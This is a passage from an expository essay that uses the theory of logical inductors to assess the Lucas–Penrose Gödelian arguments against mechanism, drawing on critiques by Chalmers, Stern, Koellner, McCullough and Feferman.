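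Löb's theorem is also a problem for idealised human reasoners. Philosophers and computer scientists often model knowledge and belief with a logic in which a person knows whatever the logic proves, draws every conclusion that follows from what she knows, and knows what she knows. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) points out that Löb's theorem applies to such a logic if she can also form sentences about her own knowledge. The usual logics of knowledge add that whatever she knows is true, and the usual logics of belief add that she never believes a contradiction. By Löb's theorem, either addition makes the logic inconsistent. The paper proposes two weaker logics that avoid the problem. Real people avoid it only because they don't follow the idealised rules.

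She does have a clear advantage over an inductor with a false axiom, because she can give the axiom up, while the inductor has to accept whatever its deductive process lists. People have abandoned axioms that once seemed evident, as they did after Bertrand Russell showed in 1902 that Gottlob Frege's system was contradictory.

We can give an inductor some of this freedom by starting it with a weak theory, just strong enough to describe programs, and treating the rest of PA as a hypothesis. Uniform non-dogmatism then gives the axioms of PA, taken together, a positive limiting probability if they are consistent. If they are inconsistent, the weak theory refutes some finite set of them, and the probability that they are all true goes to 0. The same would have happened to Frege's axioms if the inductor had treated them as a hypothesis. But the inductor also gives a positive limiting probability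 to PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent", because that theory is consistent and so no proof will ever refute it. Most mathematicians would reject that axiom, because they think the axioms of PA are true of the ordinary numbers and so can't lead to a contradiction.

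## Is well-founded credence enough to answer Lucas and Penrose?

A mechanist holds that the mind works like a machine. Logical induction suggests a reply that a mechanist could make to Lucas and Penrose:

1. People have strong but fallible grounds for believing that their mathematical reasoning is consistent, and nothing better than that.
2. A machine can have grounds of the same kind.
3. So Lucas and Penrose have not shown that people differ from machines in this respect.

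Penrose rejects the first premise because he thinks some mathematical beliefs are unassailable. Lucas comes close to accepting it, but some of what he says undermines the second premise. The main contributors to the dispute do not discuss logical inductors, so each comparison with an inductor is an inference from the theorems about inductors.

### How sure are mathematicians?

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2018), in *Incompleteness ex machina*, considers the first premise enough to answer Lucas and Penrose, because human mathematicians are no more certain of the unproved consistency of a formal system than a machine would be. He said he was about 98 per cent sure that P ≠ NP (roughly, that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check) and 99.99999 per cent sure that e + π is irrational. When a reader asked why he was so sure about e + π, he reduced the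 figure to 99.99 per cent, which made his estimated chance of error a thousand times larger, because he guessed that he would get at least one of 10,000 equally obvious questions wrong.

The experts' record also counts against certainty. Frege's system is the best-known inconsistent one, but later logicians who knew about Russell's contradiction and took care to avoid it also proposed inconsistent systems. Alonzo Church published a new foundation for logic in 1932, and in 1935 his former students Stephen Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser proved it inconsistent. In 1942 Rosser did the same for the system in W. V. Quine's 1940 textbook *Mathematical Logic*. Per Martin-Löf proposed his first theory of types in 1971, and about a year later Jean-Yves Girard derived a contradiction from it.

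In *Beyond the Doubting of a Shadow*, his reply to critics, Penrose (1996) calls Frege's mistake a correctable error. The others were correctable too, since logicians repaired those systems or salvaged large parts of them. But logicians found these errors because each led to an explicit contradiction, and a false axiom such as "PA is inconsistent" never leads to one.

None of these systems was as simple or as well tested as PA, and mathematicians' confidence varies accordingly. McCullough (1995), in *Can Humans Escape Gödel?*, says the axioms of PA are obviously true to anyone who understands plus and times, but thinks we might well run into a contradiction if we experiment with axioms about enormous infinite sets. Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, accepts that questions about the natural numbers have definite answers, but finds it highly problematic to assume that there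 is a definite totality of all *sets* of natural numbers. He quotes a 1933 lecture in which Gödel said that the axioms of set theory presuppose a kind of Platonism that "does not even produce the conviction that they are consistent". Even PA has had doubters. In 2011 the Princeton mathematician Edward Nelson announced a proof that PA is inconsistent, but withdrew it after Terence Tao and others found a mistake.

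Penrose tries to avoid these disagreements by considering only what he calls P-sentences, each of which states that a particular program never halts. These are the Π1 sentences, and most mathematicians think that each is definitely true or false. But Con(ZFC) is a P-sentence, so people who disagree about sets may also disagree about how confident to be in it. Penrose grants that beliefs about very large sets can affect which P-sentences a mathematician accepts, though he sees no serious difficulty in this.

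He also warns that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, the whole of science would collapse. Feferman's own field, proof theory, offers some reassurance, because it includes proofs that one system is consistent if another, less questionable one is. A system reducible to PA in this way appears to be enough for all the mathematics that science uses, so one can doubt ZFC without doubting physics. Proofs of this kind can reduce doubt, though they don't remove it.

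### Lucas's reply to Hutton

In 1976 Anthony Hutton argued on statistical grounds that Lucas had no right to assert his own consistency. In part of his argument, Hutton treats a mind as a selection from a list of propositions and their negations, and calculates that the selection very probably contains a contradiction. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 1,000 propositions, and that a mind accepts each proposition and each negation independently with probability 0.1. The chance that it accepts both a given proposition and its negation is 1 per cent, so the chance that it avoids this for all 1,000 is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000.

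Lucas (2003), in *This Gödel is killing me*, a reply first published in 1976, objects that people don't choose their beliefs independently, since what they already accept guides what they accept next. This seems right, and it is also true of inductors, because the prices of a sentence and its negation come to add up to about a dollar.

Hutton also used Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, to argue that anyone who claims to be consistent is claiming an infallibility that no counter-argument could undermine. Lucas replied that knowledge does not require infallibility. Someone who has looked up a train in the timetable knows when it leaves, even if she hasn't considered whether it has been derailed on its way to the station. By claiming to know, she commits herself to giving adequate reasons if challenged.

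By this standard a mathematician can know that she is consistent without being certain of it, so Lucas has more or less accepted the mechanist's first premise. He gives three reasons for the belief:

- An inconsistent mind would be prepared to affirm anything, and most people are not.
- We may have to assume our own consistency in order to think at all, much as we assume that the future will be like the past.
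- Asserting one's own consistency is partly an act of faith, like deciding to treat other people as conscious.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a contradiction may be buried so deep in someone's beliefs that she never draws absurd conclusions from it. Frege's system was inconsistent, for example, but he did not assert that 0 = 1. People might also reason by a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply everything. Even if people have to assume that they are consistent, the assumption may be false.

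Whatever these reasons are worth, a machine can have them too. It can check that it has never asserted 0 = 1, and it can take its own consistency as a working assumption, as an inductor does when it conditions on Con(Γ). If an act of faith is enough for a person, Lucas would have to explain why a machine can't make the same one.

However, one of his doubts applies to inductors. He was suspicious of using the probability calculus for a single proposition such as "I am consistent", and thought that weighing the arguments for and against it called for a different theory. An inductor does assign a price to Con(Γ), but the calibration theorems don't cover that sentence, so they don't support a price of 95 cents for it as they do for sentences that Γ settles.

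### Unassailable beliefs

Penrose thinks mathematicians can have more than strong grounds for their beliefs. He admits that they make mistakes, some of which last for years. Alfred Kempe's faulty proof of the four-colour theorem, for example, stood from 1879 to 1890. But mathematicians can normally tell whether an argument is correct if they have enough time, and Penrose infers that they have access to an ideal standard of proof. A belief that meets this standard is *unassailable*. His argument is about what people could in principle establish by this standard, so individual mistakes don't affect it.

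Penrose argues that no program can capture the ideal. If a set of rules guaranteed mathematicians' conclusions, mathematicians would have to guarantee the rules as well, and with them a Gödel sentence that the rules don't prove. McDermott (1995), in *Penrose is Wrong*, objected that he couldn't see how unassailability could be both informal and guaranteed accurate. Penrose replies that his point is exactly that no *computable* procedure could provide such a guarantee.

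This reasoning is powerful when we apply it to a particular system. Anyone who relies on PA without reservation should be equally willing to accept Con(PA). McCullough objects that people can't reason like this about everything they accept. Even if none of a person's unassailable beliefs is false, that fact cannot itself be one of them.

He illustrates this with an experiment in which probes read a woman's beliefs from her brain. A "yes" light flashes if she believes the answer to a question is yes, and a "no" light flashes if she believes it is no. The experimenter asks, "Will the 'no' light flash?" If she believes it won't, it flashes, and she is wrong. If she believes it will, only the "yes" light flashes, and she is wrong again. She can avoid error only by forming no belief. But if she reasons that her beliefs are never wrong and concludes that the "no" light therefore won't flash, that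 belief makes it flash.

An inductor avoids this trap because it has more than two possible answers. If the "no" light flashes whenever the inductor's credence that it will flash is below one half, that credence approaches one half.

In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, Chalmers turns McCullough's objection into a proof, modelled on that of the second incompleteness theorem but with "she believes" in place of "Γ proves". It concerns a reasoner who knows elementary arithmetic, believes whatever follows from her beliefs, and knows these things about herself. Whenever she believes something, she also believes that she believes it. Suppose G is a sentence that is true exactly if she does not believe G. If she is unassailably convinced that she never believes a contradiction, she can infer that she doesn't believe G. She therefore comes to believe G, and so also believes that she believes it,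 which contradicts what she inferred.

The proof doesn't assume that a program could produce her beliefs. McCullough gives the example of a theory whose axioms are those of ZFC and all the truths of arithmetic. No program can list its theorems, but the theory can define the set of its theorems, and if it is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency. Chalmers concludes that we may be sound but cannot know it unassailably. If he is right, the mechanist's first premise is true of any reasoner like this, whether or not she is a machine.

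Penrose replied by describing a system that trusts itself without contradiction. It asserts every true P-sentence and nothing else. In its private "musings" it may reflect that all its assertions are true. No program could do what this system does, so its sentence G is not a P-sentence, and the system never has to decide whether to assert it.

The example shows that a reasoner can consistently trust all its own assertions of a limited kind. But the thought "all my assertions are true" is not of that kind. Penrose's argument against machines relies on such thoughts, which he also treats as unassailable.

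### Machines that err, learn or toss coins

If people are fallible, they might be machines that sometimes make mistakes. Penrose considers this possibility by imagining robots that learn mathematics and mark the P-sentences they consider unassailable. The finished robots may be too complicated to understand, but people know the procedures that produced them, such as neural networks, simulated evolution and an artificial learning environment. Penrose argues that one could therefore treat the whole process as a single program, construct the formal system corresponding to everything the robots would ever mark, and find its Gödel sentence.

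He also holds that random elements make no fundamental difference, and a simple argument supports him. A program without any randomness can list every sentence that a robot with random elements has a better than even chance of marking. It works through the possible sequences of coin tosses, adds up the probabilities of those that lead the robot to mark a given sentence, and lists the sentence once the total exceeds one half. The standard logical induction algorithm uses no randomness in any case.

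The remaining possibility is that the robots' marked sentences include errors. Penrose argues that only a finite set of assertions is at issue, and that it would take something like a conspiracy to stop every computational procedure from weeding out the errors. For any finite set of assertions, there is indeed a program that removes exactly the false ones, because a program can contain a list of them. But Penrose gives no reason to think that the robots, or we, could always find out which program that is.

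For example, suppose Γ proves every sentence in an efficiently computable sequence. A logical inductor's credence in the nth sentence on day n is then below 99 per cent for only finitely many n. A program can contain the full list of these exceptions for any one sequence, but no single program can compute where the list ends for every such sequence.

It is also unclear which of an inductor's sentences would count as marked. The sentences to which it ever assigns a credence above 99 per cent may contradict each other, and nobody can tell from a finite record of its credences which sentences will stay above that level.

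Penrose also argues from evolution. Our ancestors had no use for mathematics that goes beyond the axioms of set theory, so natural selection is unlikely to have given us a specialised algorithm for it. He thinks selection favoured a general quality, understanding, which he takes to be non-computational. But a quality can be general and still computable. A logical inductor is computable, and it learns any pattern that a fast betting strategy could exploit, with no built-in knowledge of the subject. It is, however, much too slow to be what evolved.

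### "Suppose I am F"

In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose gave a second argument, which doesn't require anyone to examine a program and see that it is sound. Let "I am F" mean that the formal system F proves exactly what human methods of mathematical proof can establish. A mathematician then reasons as follows:

1. Suppose that I am F. Human methods of proof are sound, so F is sound.
2. Let F′ be F with "I am F" added as an axiom. On my supposition the new axiom is true, so F′ is sound too.
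3. So the Gödel sentence of F′, G(F′), is true, and F′ does not prove it.
4. I have now established "if I am F, then G(F′)". Since I am F, F proves this as well.
5. F′ has "I am F" as an axiom, so F′ proves G(F′). This contradicts step 3.
6. So I am not F, and the same goes for any other formal system.

Chalmers found this argument free of the obvious flaws in the earlier ones. He blamed the contradiction on the assumption that we know we are sound, which leads to a contradiction even without any reference to F. Penrose replied that he only needed to restrict "sound" to P-sentences.

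In *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, Stern reconstructs the argument line by line and finds that it relies on two principles: whatever is humanly provable is true, and once we have derived a sentence, we may add that it is humanly provable. John Myhill and Richard Montague showed in the early 1960s that these principles are inconsistent, though both sound harmless. Let D be a sentence that is true exactly if it is not humanly provable. If D were humanly provable, it would be true, and therefore not humanly provable. So D is not humanly provable. But this argument proves D, so by the second principle D is humanly provable.

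This reasoning doesn't involve a machine, so Penrose can't blame the contradiction on the assumption that he is one. His restriction to P-sentences doesn't help either. Stern notes that if the two principles cover only sentences of arithmetic, they no longer justify the steps that involve "I am F". Shapiro (2003) had already concluded in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument* that the usual restrictions on truth and knowability either invalidate the reasoning or rely on an assumption that a mechanist can reject.

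Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, examines Penrose's argument in DTK, a formal system with rules for truth and human provability. Gödel had held that either the mind surpasses every machine or there are mathematical problems no human could ever solve. Koellner shows that DTK proves this claim but neither proves nor refutes either half of it. Koellner also shows that Penrose's argument is invalid in DTK. Corradini and Galvan (2022), in *Analysis of Penrose’s Second Argument Formalised in DTK System*, reply that the two steps Koellner rejects are legitimate if the relevant formulas are read as arithmetical, but they agree that the argument remains partly inconclusive.

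Some consistent theories of truth allow one to refute "I am F", but Stern finds the refutation unconvincing. It uses the liar sentence, "this sentence is not true". F has ordinary logic, so it proves that either the liar sentence or its negation holds. These theories do not count that claim as true, but they count everything humanly provable as true. Humans therefore cannot prove the claim, so a human being is not F. The refutation depends on how the theories treat a paradox, and it would be strange to draw conclusions about minds from that.

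Stern also reports two results that clarify the mechanist's position. William Reinhardt showed in the 1980s that one can consistently suppose that one is a machine, but not that one also knows which machine. Timothy Carlson proved in 2000 that one can consistently know that one is *some* machine. Both results concern formal theories of knowledge in which whatever one knows is true.

### The second argument with credences below 1

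A logical inductor escapes Penrose's argument because it isn't certain that it is sound. It can't escape by not knowing which machine it is, since its sentences about itself contain its own program. A person can also escape the argument by being uncertain of their own soundness. None of the critics works this out for credences, but the arithmetic is simple.

Suppose a mathematician is 80 per cent confident that she is F, and 95 per cent confident that F′ is consistent given that she is F. She then thinks there is a 0.8 × 0.05 = 4 per cent chance that she is F and F′ is inconsistent, so she is at least 96 per cent confident of "if I am F, then G(F′)". This opinion is reasonable and leads to no contradiction, because a contradiction would require F to *prove* the conditional, and F proves only what she can establish beyond doubt.

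Penrose could lower the threshold and let F contain everything the mathematician believes with at least 95 per cent confidence. F would then contain the conditional, but she would have no reason to think that F is sound. If she holds 1,000 beliefs with exactly 95 per cent confidence, she should expect about 50 of them to be false. The beliefs in F may even be jointly inconsistent. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, for example, she can be 99.9 per cent confident that any given ticket will lose, and certain that one of them will win.

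Penrose's argument requires the mathematician both to add the conditional to F and to assume that F is sound. She can't add the conditional if F contains only certainties, and she can't assume that F is sound if it contains everything she finds very probable.

The same thing happens with an inductor over PA. Let "I am PA" state that the inductor's limiting credence in a sentence is 1 exactly when PA proves that sentence, and let F′ be PA with this statement as a new axiom. If PA is sound, the statement is true, so F′ is sound and does not prove G(F′). PA therefore does not prove "if I am PA, then G(F′)", so by non-dogmatism the inductor's limiting credence in this conditional is below 1.

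That credence can still be very high. The conditional follows from T_k, the claim that all theorems of PA up to complexity k are true, if k is large enough to cover the statement "I am PA". Some inductors settle on 99 per cent for T_k, so they settle on at least 99 per cent for the conditional.

### Can a machine have the grounds that people have?

In *The Gödelian Argument*, a talk given in 1996, Lucas (2003) describes two examinations for the mechanist's proposals. The mechanist must first vouch for the machine's consistency. If she can't, the machine is not a plausible model of a mind. If she does, Lucas takes her word for it and concludes that the machine's Gödel sentence is true. The machine fails the second examination because it can't prove that sentence.

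But Lucas's confidence in the Gödel sentence now depends on his trust in what the mechanist told him, and the machine could trust her too. An inductor that conditions on Con(Γ) becomes certain of Γ's Gödel sentence in the limit. Lucas would call the result a different machine with a new Gödel sentence. But people also learn things from others, and we don't usually say that this gives them different minds. Chalmers argues more generally that a system can learn from outside evidence that it is consistent. Gödel's theorem limits only what the system can establish with its own resources.

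Lucas believes that he could always produce the next Gödel sentence, however often the mechanist improved the machine. The sequence of improvements continues into the infinite ordinals. No algorithm can name all of these, so he says that people invent new names by ingenuity. McCullough describes a mathematician who tries this. She starts with PA, adds its Gödel sentence, and repeats the process, then combines all the resulting theories into one and starts again. Each step looks safe, but if she formalises all her reasoning, including the inference from each theory to its consistency, the resulting theory proves its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent. If she stops short of that, a program can list everything she proves.

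Lucas's talk also contains a more serious objection. PA neither proves nor refutes its Gödel sentences, so its rules allow us to treat them as true or as false. Lucas says the only reasonable choice is to treat them all as true, but the rules of PA don't favour it. People who understand what PA is about make that choice. The logical induction criterion does not require it, since an inductor over PA can settle on a probability of 1 per cent for Con(PA). If a person relied on PA for all her arithmetic and thought it almost certainly inconsistent, we would doubt that she understood what she was doing.

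So the criterion does not establish the mechanist's second premise. It allows a machine to have a high, coherent credence in its own consistency, but it doesn't ensure that the machine has any grounds for that credence.

People have several grounds for believing Con(PA). Generations of mathematicians have used PA without meeting a contradiction. Gerhard Gentzen proved Con(PA) in 1936 using a form of induction on infinite ordinals that goes beyond PA, and Lucas calls the proof very convincing. Most mathematicians also think PA's axioms are true.

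A machine can use each of these. It can keep a record of how theories have fared and trust those that have lasted. It can treat Gentzen's principle as a hypothesis and give it up if it leads to a contradiction. It can start from a theory strong enough to define truth for the sentences of PA and prove that PA's axioms are true. Lucas might say that the designer has then supplied the good judgement, and the mechanist can answer that evolution and teachers supplied ours. Gödel's theorems don't settle this dispute, because they concern what follows from a set of axioms, not which axioms or starting credences are reasonable.

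### Are an inductor's credences beliefs?

Some people would reject the mechanist's reply even if a machine's credences were flawless. In the discussion where Aaronson gave his own credences, a reader objected that a machine can output "there is a 99.9% probability that this theorem is true", but that this is different in kind from believing the theorem. Feferman agrees with Penrose that understanding is essential to mathematical thought and that machines cannot have it.

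The standard algorithm for logical induction supports these critics' case, since it would set its prices in the same way if its sentences were meaningless. But its prices do some of what beliefs do, in that they respond to proofs, fit together, and could guide an agent's choices. Whether this is enough for belief depends on whether one thinks a belief is just a state that plays a certain role or also requires understanding or conscious experience.

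This objection is separate from the Gödelian one. If a machine's outputs are never beliefs, then even a machine that could prove its own consistency would not believe it, and Gödel's theorems would be irrelevant. The Gödelian argument is about which sentences a machine can produce. Koellner deliberately limits the question to the mathematical outputs of an idealised mind and an idealised machine. Feferman also keeps the two issues apart. He finds it extremely implausible that the mind is a computer, but says that Penrose's Gödelian argument does not strengthen that conviction. Aaronson adds that anyone who appeals to the feeling of certainty might as well appeal to the taste of strawberries, without mentioning Gödel.

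Even someone who accepts that an inductor has beliefs can deny that it recognises its consistency. Recognition doesn't require certainty, since a woman can recognise a friend's voice on the telephone even though a good impressionist might have fooled her. But she has to be responding to the voice. If she greeted every caller by her friend's name, she would be right whenever the friend rang, but she wouldn't have recognised anyone. Similarly, an inductor doesn't recognise its consistency if its price for Con(PA) settles at 99 cents only because its designer added a trader to push it there.
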